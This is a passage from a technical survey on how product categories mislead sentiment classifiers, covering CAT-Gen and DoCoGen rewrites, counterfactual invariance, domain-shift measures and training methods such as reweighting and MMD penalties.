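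If product words were the main cause, CAT-Gen's search should favor certain categories. With a linear classifier like the invented one, it would move nearly every positive review to the category with the most negative weight, and nearly every negative review to the one with the most positive weight. CAT-Gen attacked a convolutional network, so the pattern would be less regular, but counting the chosen categories would still help test this explanation. A network retrained on the same reviews would learn much the same links between product words and sentiment, which could explain why half of CAT-Gen's successful attacks also fooled a retrained network, unless changed labels were responsible.

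Wang and Culotta also ran the opposite experiment, in which they kept the subject of 500 Kindle sentences and reversed the opinion with as few edits as possible. The accuracy of logistic regression fell from 88.8% to 51.4%, and that of an LSTM from 90.8% to 64.2%. They attribute the drop to spurious correlations, since words such as "free" stayed in place and still counted toward the old label. That is probably only part of the explanation, because one of their classifiers had a weight of −2.592 for "boring" but only +0.734 for "interesting". Replacing "boring" with "interesting" would therefore leave weak evidence for the new label even if every other word were neutral.

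Larger networks pick up such links too. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT to predict whether a reviewed product had a "Clothing" tag, using reviews selected so that the tag was correlated with sentiment. BERT learned to use sentiment as a clue to the tag, and its accuracy dropped sharply on test reviews where the correlation was reversed. Sentiment misled a product classifier in this experiment, but product category can mislead a sentiment classifier in the same way. Klein's probes, which came to associate first-person wording with sentiment, are a closer parallel.

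### Words that change sense with the product

"Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but not for brakes. *Learning Domain-Sensitive and Sentiment-Aware Word Embeddings* (2018) gives similar examples from Amazon's categories. In book reviews "mysterious" is praise for a story, while in electronics reviews it typically describes a device that breaks down for no clear reason. "Die" is said of characters in book reviews and, presumably, of batteries in electronics reviews, whereas "great" is positive in every category.

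A classifier with one weight per word can't represent a word that is positive in one category and negative in another. If its training data contains more books than electronics, "mysterious" will get a positive weight, which then raises the score of a review complaining about a laptop's "mysterious" crashes. The convolutional network that CAT-Gen attacked can do a little better, because a filter might respond to "predictable plot" as a phrase. But its filters are too short to connect "predictable" to a product named ten words earlier. BERT can make that connection if its training data has enough examples.

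Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, measured how much these words worsen the results of the simplest kind of classifier, which looks up each word in a fixed list of positive and negative words. The list had "crush" and "cold" as negative, although blenders are meant to crush ice and fridges are meant to be cold. Their program finds such words without labelled reviews, by looking at which words reviewers join with "and" or "but". If reviewers write "cold and" before a positive word, "cold" is probably positive too, and if they write "cold but", it is probably negative. The program starts with the list's sentiment for each word and revises it as the evidence from these pairs spreads from word to word.

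Experts checked its top 20 suggestions for each of four subjects (fridges, blenders, washing machines and films) and accepted between 12 and 15 of them. Correcting only those words raised the average accuracy from 61.4% to 79.3%. All 925 test sentences contained words that the correction could affect, so the gain over all reviews would be much smaller. Wang, Lv and colleagues also note that a classifier trained on labelled reviews from the right domain has already learned these meanings. Training on ten categories covers all the meanings too, but the classifier can use them only if it can identify which product a word refers to.

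A category change is harder to judge when a word is criticism in one category and praise in another. Suppose a customer complains that a thriller is predictable, and a program rewrites the review to say that a car's brakes are predictable. The complaint has become praise, so a classifier is right to change its label. A better program would write that the brakes are unpredictable, which is still a complaint. A classifier that had learned from novels that "unpredictable" is praise might label this review positive, which would make it a real adversarial example.

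### Text unlike the training data

Training a classifier on reviews that customers wrote doesn't determine how it will label text that no customer would write. In ordinary reviews, "only problem" usually introduces a fault, so a convolutional network may have filters that respond strongly to the phrase. In the phone-case review, what follows the phrase makes no sense, but the filters would still respond.

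Logistic regression ignores word order, so broken grammar can't mislead it, though wrong words can. A rough check is to run logistic regression and the convolutional network on the same rewrites. If the network failed far more often, relative to each classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews, clumsy phrasing would be a likely reason. If both failed on mostly the same rewrites, the words themselves would be a better explanation.

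Clumsy phrasing is much less of a problem with newer generators. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, people distinguished real reviews from generated ones with 50.8% accuracy, and the best of seven language models reached 50.0%, no better than guessing. The models called almost every review real, so they caught only 9% of the fakes, compared with 35.8% for people. These results show that the generated reviews were convincing, but they are weaker evidence that the reviews were statistically the same as real ones. A detector trained on examples of both might do far better, and a sentiment classifier could respond to regularities that neither people nor prompted models detect. Ordinary paraphrasing by Llama 3.3 changed many predictions of the lie detector that Pfründer and colleagues attacked, although the paraphrases were presumably fluent.

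### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues turned the idea that an irrelevant change shouldn't affect a prediction into a definition. Let $Z$ be the irrelevant property, here the product category. Let $X(z)$ be the review that would have existed if the category had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all categories } z \text{ and } z',$$

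apart from cases that have zero probability. If $X(\text{kitchen})$ is the knife review, $X(\text{phones})$ is what the same customer, equally satisfied, would have written about a phone case.

Nobody can observe both a review and the version its writer would have written about a product in another category. CAT-Gen and DoCoGen try to construct the missing version, which introduces errors. Veitch and colleagues looked for a consequence of invariance that they could check on ordinary reviews, and found that it depends on the causal structure of the data.

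In some tasks the text shapes the label. One example is the number of "helpful" votes a review receives, because people vote after reading it. With star ratings the label shapes the text, because the customer has an opinion before writing the review. The product also shapes the text. Words such as "amazing" depend only on the opinion, words such as "knife" depend only on the product, and phrases such as "stays sharp" depend on both.

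Category and sentiment can be linked in the data even though neither causes the other. They may share a cause, such as the reviewer's temperament, if people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes. The way reviews are selected can also create a link. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. Horror will then look like a sign of quality. CAT-Gen's limit of 25 tokens could have had a similar effect if short reviews are more often positive in some categories than in others.

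An invariant classifier can use only the parts of the text that the product doesn't influence. When the label shapes the text, those parts depend on the customer's opinion and on chance. Once the opinion is known, the category therefore gives no further information about them, or about a prediction based on them. In symbols,

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y,$$

which means that among reviews with the same sentiment $Y$, the predictions must not depend on the category.

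In an invented example, a shop has 1,000 reviews of kitchen goods, 700 of them positive, and 1,000 reviews of phones, 400 of them positive. Two classifiers label all 2,000 reviews.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive kitchen reviews labelled positive | 90% | 95% |
| Positive phone reviews labelled positive | 90% | 85% |
| Negative kitchen reviews labelled positive | 10% | 20% |
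| Negative phone reviews labelled positive | 10% | 5% |
| Accuracy on these reviews | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy if phones had 700 positive reviews and kitchen goods 400 | 90.0% | 87.0% |

Classifier A passes the test and B fails, because B is more likely to label a review positive when it is about kitchen goods. B is slightly more accurate on the shop's current reviews, so ordinary training would favour it, but it loses this advantage when the link between product and sentiment reverses.

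Classifier A passes even though it labels 66% of kitchen reviews positive and only 42% of phone reviews. Kitchen goods get more praise than phones in this shop, so the overall rates should differ, and a test that required them to be equal would wrongly fail A. Veitch and colleagues derive the equal-rates condition for some tasks in which the text shapes the label, and they warn that the two conditions are generally incompatible. Which condition a training method should enforce therefore depends on how the data came about.

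### Why passing the test is not enough

The test compares groups of reviews, but invariance concerns each review separately. For example, a set of 100 positive reviews might include 10 that are very brief and another 10 that are ironic. Classifier A might misjudge the brief reviews when they are about kitchen goods and the ironic ones when they are about phones. It would still label 90% of the reviews correctly in either category and pass the test. But changing the category of all 100 reviews from kitchen goods to phones would change 20 predictions, because the classifier would now get the brief reviews right and the ironic ones wrong.

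Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, work out the general case for two categories and two possible predictions. Suppose that the classifier labels the same share $p$ of reviews negative in both categories. The share of reviews whose prediction survives the swap can then lie anywhere from

$$|1 - 2p| \quad \text{to} \quad 1.$$

Classifier A labels 10% of positive reviews negative ($p = 0.1$), so between 80% and 100% of its predictions on these reviews stay the same when the category changes. The minimum is 80% only because $p$ is so small. If $p$ were 0.5, the classifier could pass the test and still change every prediction. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of such independence conditions, by itself, limits how often predictions change.

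They also prove that when all the variables are discrete, almost every causal model allows exact invariance only for classifiers that ignore everything the changed property influences. If the product influenced every part of a review, an invariant classifier would have to give every review the same label. Exact invariance is probably too strict a requirement in practice. A classifier that changed its label on 1 review in 1,000 would not meet the definition but would still satisfy most shops, so it makes more sense to measure how often the label changes than to test whether it ever does.

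A classifier that fails the test, by treating equally positive reviews differently depending on their category, can't be invariant to category, provided that the causal account is right and the star ratings reflect what customers thought. The test also takes very little work to run, since the McAuley Lab's collection already has ratings and categories for hundreds of millions of reviews. To learn how many individual predictions change, researchers still need pairs of reviews, which require programs to rewrite the reviews and people to check the results.

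### What an invariant classifier gives up

In a knife review, "stays sharp" is strong evidence of the customer's opinion. But the phrase appears partly because the product is a knife, so an invariant classifier can't rely on it. The same applies to "predictable", "crush" and "mysterious". Veitch and colleagues show that the best invariant classifier ignores such evidence even when it would help in every category.

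The cost could be substantial. Suppose that 80% of reviews contain general words of praise or blame and the other 20% contain only product-specific ones, such as "the blade went dull in a week". An ordinary classifier that understood both kinds might be right 95% of the time. An invariant classifier that was right on 95% of the first group and guessed on the rest would have an accuracy of

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 86\%.$$

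A customer with an excellent knife may have a phone case that falls off. A classifier therefore can't rely on treating "stays sharp" about a knife and "fits snugly" about a phone case as the same praise. Doing so would keep it invariant to a change of category only if every customer who wrote the first phrase would also have written the second.

Making a classifier invariant to product category doesn't reduce its accuracy in what Veitch and colleagues call the purely spurious case, where the category and the words that the product doesn't influence together contain everything the review can reveal about sentiment. Their example of an almost purely spurious link was artificial. They altered common words such as "the" so that the spelling carried information about the label. Product categories don't fit this case, because a word like "sharp" can help a classifier judge reviews of knives. A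 shop that sells only knives should therefore not use a classifier that ignores the word, but a shop about to add phone cases might accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for stability across categories.

The guarantee that comes with invariance is also limited. Veitch and colleagues prove that, when the label shapes the text, the invariant classifier that does best on the training data also does best, among invariant classifiers, after a domain shift, which is a difference between the kind of text a model learned from and the kind it is used on. But their proof covers only shifts that change the link between category and sentiment, for instance if phones improve and stop attracting complaints. It assumes that all the categories were in the training data, so it does not apply to products from a new category.

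### Source drop and target drop

For new products, researchers usually train a classifier on one category and test it on real reviews from another. This avoids strange generated text and doubt about whether a rewrite kept the original review's sentiment. But different customers wrote the two sets of reviews, and one set may be harder to classify.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, a group that includes three of DoCoGen's researchers, separate these effects with two measures. Suppose that a classifier trained on kitchen goods is right on 92% of kitchen reviews and 84% of phone reviews, and that the same kind of classifier trained on phones is right on 86% of phone reviews. Then

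$$\text{source drop} = 92 - 84 = 8 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{target drop} = 86 - 84 = 2 \text{ points}.$$

The source drop is the fall in performance a shop would notice when it started selling phones. The target drop is how much the shop could gain by training the classifier on phone reviews instead. The 6-point difference reflects how much harder phone reviews are for this kind of classifier, whichever reviews it is trained on. Someone who knew only the source drop would conclude that the classifier copes badly with new products, although most of the drop occurs because phone reviews are harder to classify.

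A classifier can also seem to have no trouble with a new category when the change has reduced its accuracy. Suppose a classifier trained on difficult book reviews scores 86% on books and 90% on kitchen goods. If training on kitchen reviews would have given 94% on kitchen goods, the target drop is 4 points. A shop can't detect this drop without labelled reviews from the new category, which it often lacks.

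### More than 14,000 domain shifts

Calderon, Porat and colleagues measured over 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 models and seven tasks. Their sentiment data consisted of Amazon reviews of appliances, beauty products, books, games and software, plus airline reviews, with 10,000 training reviews per category. They report F1 scores, which are close to accuracy here because the labels were balanced.

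Large fine-tuned models lost little on average. DeBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, scored 96.2 on its own category and 94.1 on the others, and RoBERTa-large scored 95.8 and 92.8. Some individual shifts were much worse, with RoBERTa-large showing a source drop of up to 13.9 points and a target drop of up to 19.8. The airline reviews come from a different source, so the worst cases may involve shifts between product and airline reviews rather than between two product categories.

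The study also tested few-shot language models, which are not trained on the task but are given a few labelled examples in the prompt. For these models, a domain shift means that the examples come from a different category than the review being labelled. To limit costs, Calderon, Porat and colleagues tested these models only on reviews of airlines, beauty products and books, with 200 test reviews per category and four examples per prompt.

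| Model | Same category | Other categories | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 95.5 | 91.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 94.1 | 93.9 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8 | 80.9 | 11.0 | 5.7 |

GPT-4 looks slightly less robust than the fine-tuned model when judged by its worst source drop. But its worst target drop is only a fifth as large, so it mostly did worse on categories that were harder for it anyway. Differences in difficulty between categories accounted for 94% of the variation in source drops on sentiment across the few-shot models and 34% across the fine-tuned models. With 200 reviews per category, a gap of a point or two between scores could be chance, but the difference in target drops is too large for that.

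Differences in vocabulary seem to be a large part of the problem for fine-tuned models. On sentiment, their target drops correlated at 0.73 with a measure of how much two categories differ in word frequencies, compared with 0.12 for few-shot models. In another test, Calderon, Porat and colleagues kept the word vectors of a smaller RoBERTa model fixed during fine-tuning. Its score on its own category stayed at 95.1, its average on other categories rose by half a point, and its worst target drop fell from 19.2 to 13.0. Evidently, the changes that fine-tuning had made to the word vectors helped little on the model's own category and hurt its performance on others.

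These results can't show what happens when a product's name acquires a weight, as "knife" and "phone" did in the invented classifier. Each fine-tuned model learned from a single category with balanced labels, so the category's name had no link to sentiment. The drops must come from other sources, including words like "free", words that change sense and words the model had rarely seen. Reviews in real shops aren't balanced, which could make the worst cases more severe. When Calderon, Porat and colleagues let the mix of answers vary between domains in a question-answering task, RoBERTa-large's average drop hardly changed, but its worst target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6 points.

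CAT-Gen's victim classifier lost about 14 points, far more than the average loss of 2 or 3. Yet it had presumably trained on reviews from all ten categories, so it was not tested on unfamiliar products. It was a much weaker network than DeBERTa, which may account for some of the difference. The rest probably comes more from the search for the most damaging of nine rewrites, and from the quality of those rewrites, than from any general difficulty in moving between products.

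### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 15 Amazon categories, from gift cards to video games, using 1,000 positive, 1,000 neutral and 1,000 negative reviews from each category. The average accuracy was 57.4% for a linear model based on word counts, 73.0% for RoBERTa, 74.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 75.1% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are much lower than those for tests with only positive and negative labels, because the models also had to identify neutral reviews.

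The accuracy of sentiment classifiers varied little between product categories, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In the same study, the accuracy of offensive-language classifiers varied almost twice as much between 15 American cities. This suggests that sentiment analysis will work about as well on pet supplies as on software.

Steady accuracy across categories is weaker evidence that the models ignore the product. On equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the invented classifier B would score 87.5% on kitchen goods and 90% on phones, which is nearly as steady. Yet its accuracy differs between the two categories by 10 points on equally positive reviews and by 15 points on equally negative ones. These differences are in opposite directions, so they largely cancel in the overall score. Rammouz and colleagues could look for this in their own results by comparing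 categories separately for each label, the test that Veitch and colleagues derived.

Fine-tuned models may have lost the lead they had on familiar categories in 2023. On Amazon Polarity, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 97.2% in tests by Sada and colleagues, slightly below all the prompted language models. In tests by Rajiv and colleagues, a smaller fine-tuned model, mDeBERTa, correctly classified 92.2% of French reviews and 88.4% of Japanese ones, several points below all three language models. A prompted model has no labelled training set from which to learn that phone reviews are usually complaints, but it could have learned such links from the many reviews with star ratings on the web.

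Scores this high leave little room for large differences between categories, but they don't rule them out. If a category made up a tenth of the reviews and contained all of a model's 2% of errors, accuracy in that category would be 80%. Sada and colleagues tested the language models on 500 reviews, so a score of 98.0% means ten mistakes, which is too few to show whether they are concentrated in particular products. *RoIt-XMASA* (2026) reports results by category for four open language models on Italian and Romanian reviews, but its categories are books, films and music, which are much more alike than knives and phone cases.

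## Training classifiers to ignore the product category

Ordinary training does not penalise a classifier for relying on a product word that happens to predict the label. Researchers have tried adding successful attacks to the training data, adding rewritten reviews whether or not they fool a classifier, and penalising predictions that depend on an irrelevant property, such as the product category.

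### Adversarial training with CAT-Gen

Wang and colleagues divided the successful attacks from each of three methods into two sets. They added one set to the ordinary training reviews, retrained the convolutional network, and tested it on the other set, which had 1,000 texts.

| Training data | Ordinary reviews | TextFooler attacks | NL-adv attacks | CAT-Gen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews only | 91.9% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
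| With TextFooler attacks | 92.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 52.7% |
| With NL-adv attacks | 92.2% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 51.2% |
| With CAT-Gen attacks | 92.4% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 92.5% |

Adding CAT-Gen's attacks to the training data raised accuracy on further CAT-Gen attacks by 43 points. The extra data did no harm to accuracy on ordinary reviews, which rose by half a point, though that gain could easily be variation between training runs.

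The improvement did not carry over to the word-level attacks, TextFooler and NL-adv, where training on CAT-Gen's texts changed accuracy by no more than half a point. This training "maintains high accuracy on baseline attacks", as Wang and colleagues write, but so does retraining on ordinary reviews alone. Training on the word-level attacks raised accuracy on CAT-Gen's texts by only 1.9 points in one case and 3.4 in the other, and most of that could be due to chance. Training on either word-level attack did improve accuracy on the other, and the gain was larger when the classifier was trained on TextFooler's examples and tested on NL-adv's.

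One explanation is that the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses. Word-level attacks often substitute unusual synonyms, such as "chitchat" for "talking", and a network can learn from a few examples that these words mean little for sentiment. CAT-Gen mostly introduces ordinary words from other product categories, so learning to ignore "chitchat" would not teach a network to ignore "case" or "fabric".

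### Why 92.5% may be too good

After this training, the network was as accurate on CAT-Gen's attacks as on reviews written by customers. This is surprising because CAT-Gen's published examples read oddly.

It is especially surprising if some of the labels were wrong. Suppose that a share $s$ of the held-out attacks had really changed their sentiment, and that the network judged the sentiment of any text correctly 92% of the time. It would then agree with the original labels on

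$$0.92\,(1-s) + 0.08\,s$$

of the attacks. If $s$ were 0.46, the share that could explain CAT-Gen's strong transfer to other classifiers, the result would be about 53%. A score of 92.5% therefore means either that hardly any labels were wrong or that the network had learned to reproduce the wrong ones.

The retrained network could have learned to predict the labels of held-out attacks from phrases that the generator tends to produce. Every attack in the extra training data is a text that the old network misclassified, so certain phrases appear there with the opposite of their usual label. For example, customers often write "only problem is" but hardly ever "only problem because". A filter three words wide could learn to count the second phrase as positive without affecting the first. If CAT-Gen produces the same odd phrases repeatedly, they also appear in the held-out attacks, where they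 help the network predict the labels equally well whether those labels are right or wrong.

The results don't show which explanation is correct, and Wang and colleagues don't report either of two tests that could help. The first is to test the retrained network on CAT-Gen rewrites that the original network did not misclassify. If the retrained network had learned to reverse its classification of generated text, it would do worse on these. The second is to run CAT-Gen again against the retrained network, because the held-out attacks were the ones that worked against the original. Wang and colleagues also don't say how many attacks they added to the 160,000 training reviews, so it is unclear how much data the improvement required.

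The most convincing test would use category changes from a different generator, with labels that people had checked.

### DoCoGen's rewrites as extra training data

Calderon and colleagues added rewrites to the training data without first selecting the ones that fooled a classifier, which makes wrong labels less of a problem. In the invented example, the sentiment had changed in 15% of all rewrites but in 61% of the apparently successful attacks. A training set made up only of successful attacks would therefore have about four times the proportion of wrong labels.

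Each run started with only 100 labelled reviews from a single category, and DoCoGen generated 16 rewrites of each. Calderon and colleagues trained a T5-based classifier on the originals and the rewrites, then tested it on real reviews from another category. They repeated this with 25 random seeds, drawing new training reviews each time.

In 12 of the tests, the target was one of the four categories that DoCoGen had unlabelled text from (airlines, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods). In the other eight, the target was books or restaurants, and DoCoGen had no text from either. The table shows average accuracy.

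| Training data | Unlabelled target text available | No target text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labelled reviews | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| With random insertions, swaps, deletions and synonyms | 79.5% | 81.4% |
| With random words masked and refilled by an ordinary language model | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| With random words masked and refilled by DoCoGen's method | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| With DoCoGen's rewrites | 81.5% | 82.1% |
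| With DoCoGen's rewrites, filtered | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| With matching labelled reviews from the target category | 86.6% | 85.8% |

The filtered rewrites added 3.0 points when target text was available and 2.3 when it wasn't. The last row, meant as an upper limit, shows the result of adding, for each training review, the most similar real review from the target category with the same label. DoCoGen closed about two fifths of the gap to this limit in both settings. The filtered rewrites beat the limit in three of the 20 tests, all with kitchen goods as the source, so it isn't strict.

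The largest gain was for a classifier trained on kitchen reviews and tested on airline reviews, whose accuracy rose from 72.5% to 81.4%. Accuracy also rose for all six pairs made up of DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, by an average of 2.8 points.

It is less clear how much of the benefit came from changing the category. When target text was available, masking category words added 2.0 points more than masking random words and refilling them with the same method. On books and restaurants, the difference was only 0.2 points, so most of the unfiltered gain there may have come from more varied training text. The filter then added another 0.7 points.

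PERL did equally well, reaching 81.9% without rewriting any text. It trains a model on unlabelled text from both categories, with an emphasis on words that are useful in each. PERL uses BERT rather than T5, so the comparison isn't exact. Combining PERL with DoCoGen gave 82.6% and cut the standard deviation between runs from 3.6 points to 2.1.

### When the gain disappears

Calderon and colleagues also gave the classifier more labelled reviews from electronics or kitchen goods. Adding rewrites made no difference once the classifier was more than about 85% accurate without them and had stopped improving quickly. They think that a classifier with few examples picks up accidental links between a category's words and the label, and that a larger sample removes many of these links by itself. Wrong labels in the rewrites could also do more harm to a classifier that is already mostly right.

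The fine-tuned DeBERTa-large model averaged 94.1 on categories it had not trained on, and prompted language models now label about 98% of English Amazon reviews correctly. Training on these rewrites therefore probably can't add much accuracy on such reviews. It might still make predictions more stable when the product changes, but Calderon and colleagues measured only accuracy on real reviews, not how often changing the category changed the prediction.

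Even for a weak classifier, labelling some reviews from the new category may be easier than generating rewrites. *BanglaSentNet* (2025) tests a Bangla sentiment system on text from new domains and reports that 50 labelled examples from the target domain raised the system's F1 score by 2.5 to 3.8 points. DoCoGen's rewrites raised accuracy by about as much, although the language, model and measure all differ.

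### Changing the opinion and keeping the subject

Changing a review's sentiment while keeping its product also breaks the link between product and label. Wang and Culotta replaced words of praise or blame with their antonyms and reversed the label. For every complaint about a free book, this adds praise for a free book, so "free" becomes about equally common under both labels, even if no one has identified it as the problem.

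The program first looks for words that really determine sentiment. It takes the words with the largest weights in an ordinary classifier, then searches for pairs of reviews, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film", that have opposite labels and are almost identical apart from one such word. If it finds a close enough pair, it selects the word and looks up its antonym. On Kindle reviews it selected 23 words, and people agreed that 19 of them determine sentiment.

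Training on the extra reviews shrank the weight of "free" from −1.41 to −0.919. In the film classifier, the weight of "movie" went from −0.236 to almost zero, the weight of "good" tripled, and the classifier no longer mislabeled "Really good movie". Logistic regression improved from 51.4% to 62.4% on Kindle sentences whose opinion a person had reversed, but fell 2.2 points on ordinary sentences.

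When annotators picked the sentiment words from the whole vocabulary, accuracy on the reversed sentences rose to 72.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ones dropped from 88.8% to 75.2%. With the same data, an LSTM scored 84.0% on the reversed sentences and 86.4% on ordinary ones. The reversed sentences keep the subject and change the opinion, so they test whether a classifier responds to sentiment words. Smaller weights on product words should also help when the product changes, but Wang and Culotta did not test that.

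### Rewrites by language models

Language models can add a topic to a review instead of replacing one. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to do this for topics that were much more common under one label than the other. If most restaurant reviews that mentioned food were positive, ChatGPT added a mention of food to negative reviews that had none, keeping the sentiment negative. For example, it added "a small cafe with limited choices" to a negative review of a zoo.

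Zhou and colleagues measured bias by comparing accuracy on texts with and without a topic $c$, separately for each label:

$$\text{Bias}(c) = \Delta_{\text{positive}} - \Delta_{\text{negative}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the accuracy with the topic minus the accuracy without it. A score of zero means that the topic doesn't push predictions towards either label. The invented classifier B, which was 10 points more accurate on positive kitchen reviews than on positive phone reviews and 15 points less accurate on negative ones, would score 25.

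A fine-tuned DistilBERT showed noticeable bias on eight topics, with an average size of 4.9 points. Adding ChatGPT's rewrites reduced the average to 2.7, and deleting reviews until the labels were balanced reduced it to 3.4. Blanking out the ten words most typical of each topic reduced it only to about 4.4, so a topic can evidently influence a classifier through many other words.

Nearly half of the total reduction came from one topic, music in film reviews, where the bias fell from 12.1 to 4.1. For style in shoe reviews it fell only from 11.6 to 9.2, and for colour it rose slightly. Zhou and colleagues looked at one example to check that the sentiment was unchanged, so some of the new labels may be wrong. But adding a sentence should be safer than changing a product, because it keeps all the customer's own words.

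The examples in a prompt can also mislead a model by linking a topic to a label. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight labelled examples in which the topic always appeared with the same label. The average size of the model's bias across their 12 sentiment tests was 4.4 points, compared with 3.6 when the examples were balanced. Balancing the examples requires no extra computation, but most of the bias remained.

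### Rewriting compared with reweighting

Before paying for rewrites, a researcher could simply give more weight to the reviews that go against the trend. For a review with label $y$ and category $k$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(k)}{P(y,k)},$$

which makes label and category unrelated in the weighted data. Suppose that a shop has 1,000 phone reviews, 950 of them complaints, and 1,000 knife reviews, 950 of them positive. Each of the 50 positive phone reviews then has a weight of $0.25/0.025 = 10$. The classifier has to learn what satisfied phone customers write from those 50 reviews, and an odd one among them counts ten times. A good rewriting program could turn the 950 positive knife reviews into positive phone reviews instead.

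*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument formally. Its bound on the error from reweighting grows as the label and the irrelevant property become more closely linked. Its bound for rewriting doesn't grow with that link, but it includes a term for how far the rewrites are from what people would have written.

A test of the idea used short restaurant reviews, selected so that mentioning food correlated at 0.72 with the rating. Logistic regression was 85% accurate on the original data and 64% accurate with this correlation.

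| Method | Original data | Data with the misleading link |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
| Language model writes more examples | 80% | 62% |
| Language model rewrites, guided by matched reviews | 84% | 75% |

The successful version matched real reviews that had similar ratings but differed in whether they mentioned food, then used a language model to rewrite each review in the style of its matches. When the language model simply wrote more examples, accuracy was lower than with no correction.

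In a simulation by Feder and colleagues, rewrites that moved the irrelevant property only about a fifth of the way to its new value still beat reweighting when that property was strongly linked to the label. Such a rewrite is like a knife review turned into a phone review with most of the knife words left in. The simulated rewrites never damaged the evidence for the label, so the result doesn't indicate how often rewriting can change a review's sentiment before the classifier gets worse.

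No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a sentiment classifier on reviews that a language model rewrote from one product category to another. The closest study is probably *LACA* (Šmíd, Přibáň and Král, 2025), which transfers a sentiment model between languages rather than product categories. The sentiment model, trained in one language, first labels reviews in another. A language model then writes new sentences that fit those labels better than the original reviews did, and the sentiment model trains on the new sentences. Across six languages, this beat earlier translation-based methods.

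The same procedure could work for a new product category. A classifier trained on knife reviews would label some phone reviews, many of them wrongly, and a language model would write phone reviews to match those labels. This method wouldn't assume that a review keeps its sentiment when the product changes. But a label would be correct only if the language model wrote a review that fit it, so a lukewarm sentence written for a positive label would still be a bad training example.

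### Penalising dependence on the category

The methods of Veitch and colleagues don't require any rewrites. Training compares the classifier's predictions for different groups of reviews and adds a penalty if they differ. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of predictions that is zero when their distributions are the same. For kitchen goods and phones, the marginal penalty is

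$$\text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid \text{kitchen}),\; P(f(X) \mid \text{phones})\big)$$

and the conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each sentiment:

$$\sum_{y} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid \text{kitchen}, y),\; P(f(X) \mid \text{phones}, y)\big).$$

Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

The conditional penalty suits star ratings because customers form their opinions before they write the text. The marginal penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. If 70% of kitchen reviews and 40% of phone reviews are positive, a perfect classifier labels 70% and 40% of them positive. To make those rates equal, the classifier would need error rates in the two categories that add up to at least 30 percentage points. If both categories had the same number of reviews, its overall accuracy could not exceed 85%.

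In the synthetic test, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to predict the sentiment of clothing reviews after linking an irrelevant property, the spelling of "the" and "a", to the sentiment label. They then swapped the spellings and counted how many of BERT's predictions changed. With the conditional penalty, only 1.4% changed. The lowest figure with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough to keep predictions very stable severely lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews.

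This is a clean test because a program can swap the spelling exactly without changing the sentiment. Ignoring the spelling is also easier than ignoring a product, because the artificial spelling has no meaning.

In the tests on natural data, sentiment was the irrelevant property, and BERT predicted either the "Clothing" tag or whether readers had found a review helpful. Veitch and colleagues then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The penalty suited to each task made predictions change less after the swaps, while the marginal penalty made the clothing classifier more sensitive to them than it was with no penalty. These experiments show that the method can work on real reviews, but they don't test whether a sentiment classifier can learn to ignore the product.

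The penalties also somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training set, as theory predicts for a classifier that can no longer use a helpful shortcut. When the relationship between readers' judgements of helpfulness and sentiment was reversed between training and testing, an ordinary classifier could do worse than chance, and the penalised ones were much more accurate. On a separate task, judging whether two sentences contradict each other, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst-affected group and slightly lowered it overall. Too strong a penalty made the model give the same answer to everything, which satisfies the penalty perfectly, so researchers have to monitor accuracy while they choose $\lambda$.

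### The closest tests on category and sentiment

The DoCoGen experiments include domain-adversarial training, which resembles the marginal penalty, with sentiment as the label. A second network predicts the category from the classifier's internal representation of a review, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions worse. This method raised average accuracy from 78.8% to 79.9% when text from the target category was available, but lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 80.2% when no such text was available.

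Most of the average improvement came from tests on airline reviews, particularly the move from kitchen goods to airlines, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 81.0%. Across the six pairs of product categories, accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points when the category was hidden, but rose by 2.8 points with DoCoGen's rewrites. Hiding the category therefore seems not to have helped classifiers move between kinds of product.

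This comparison is somewhat unfair to invariance methods. All the labelled reviews in each run came from one category, so the method had no link between category and sentiment to remove. A better test would train the classifier on several categories with different shares of complaints, then reverse those shares in the test data.

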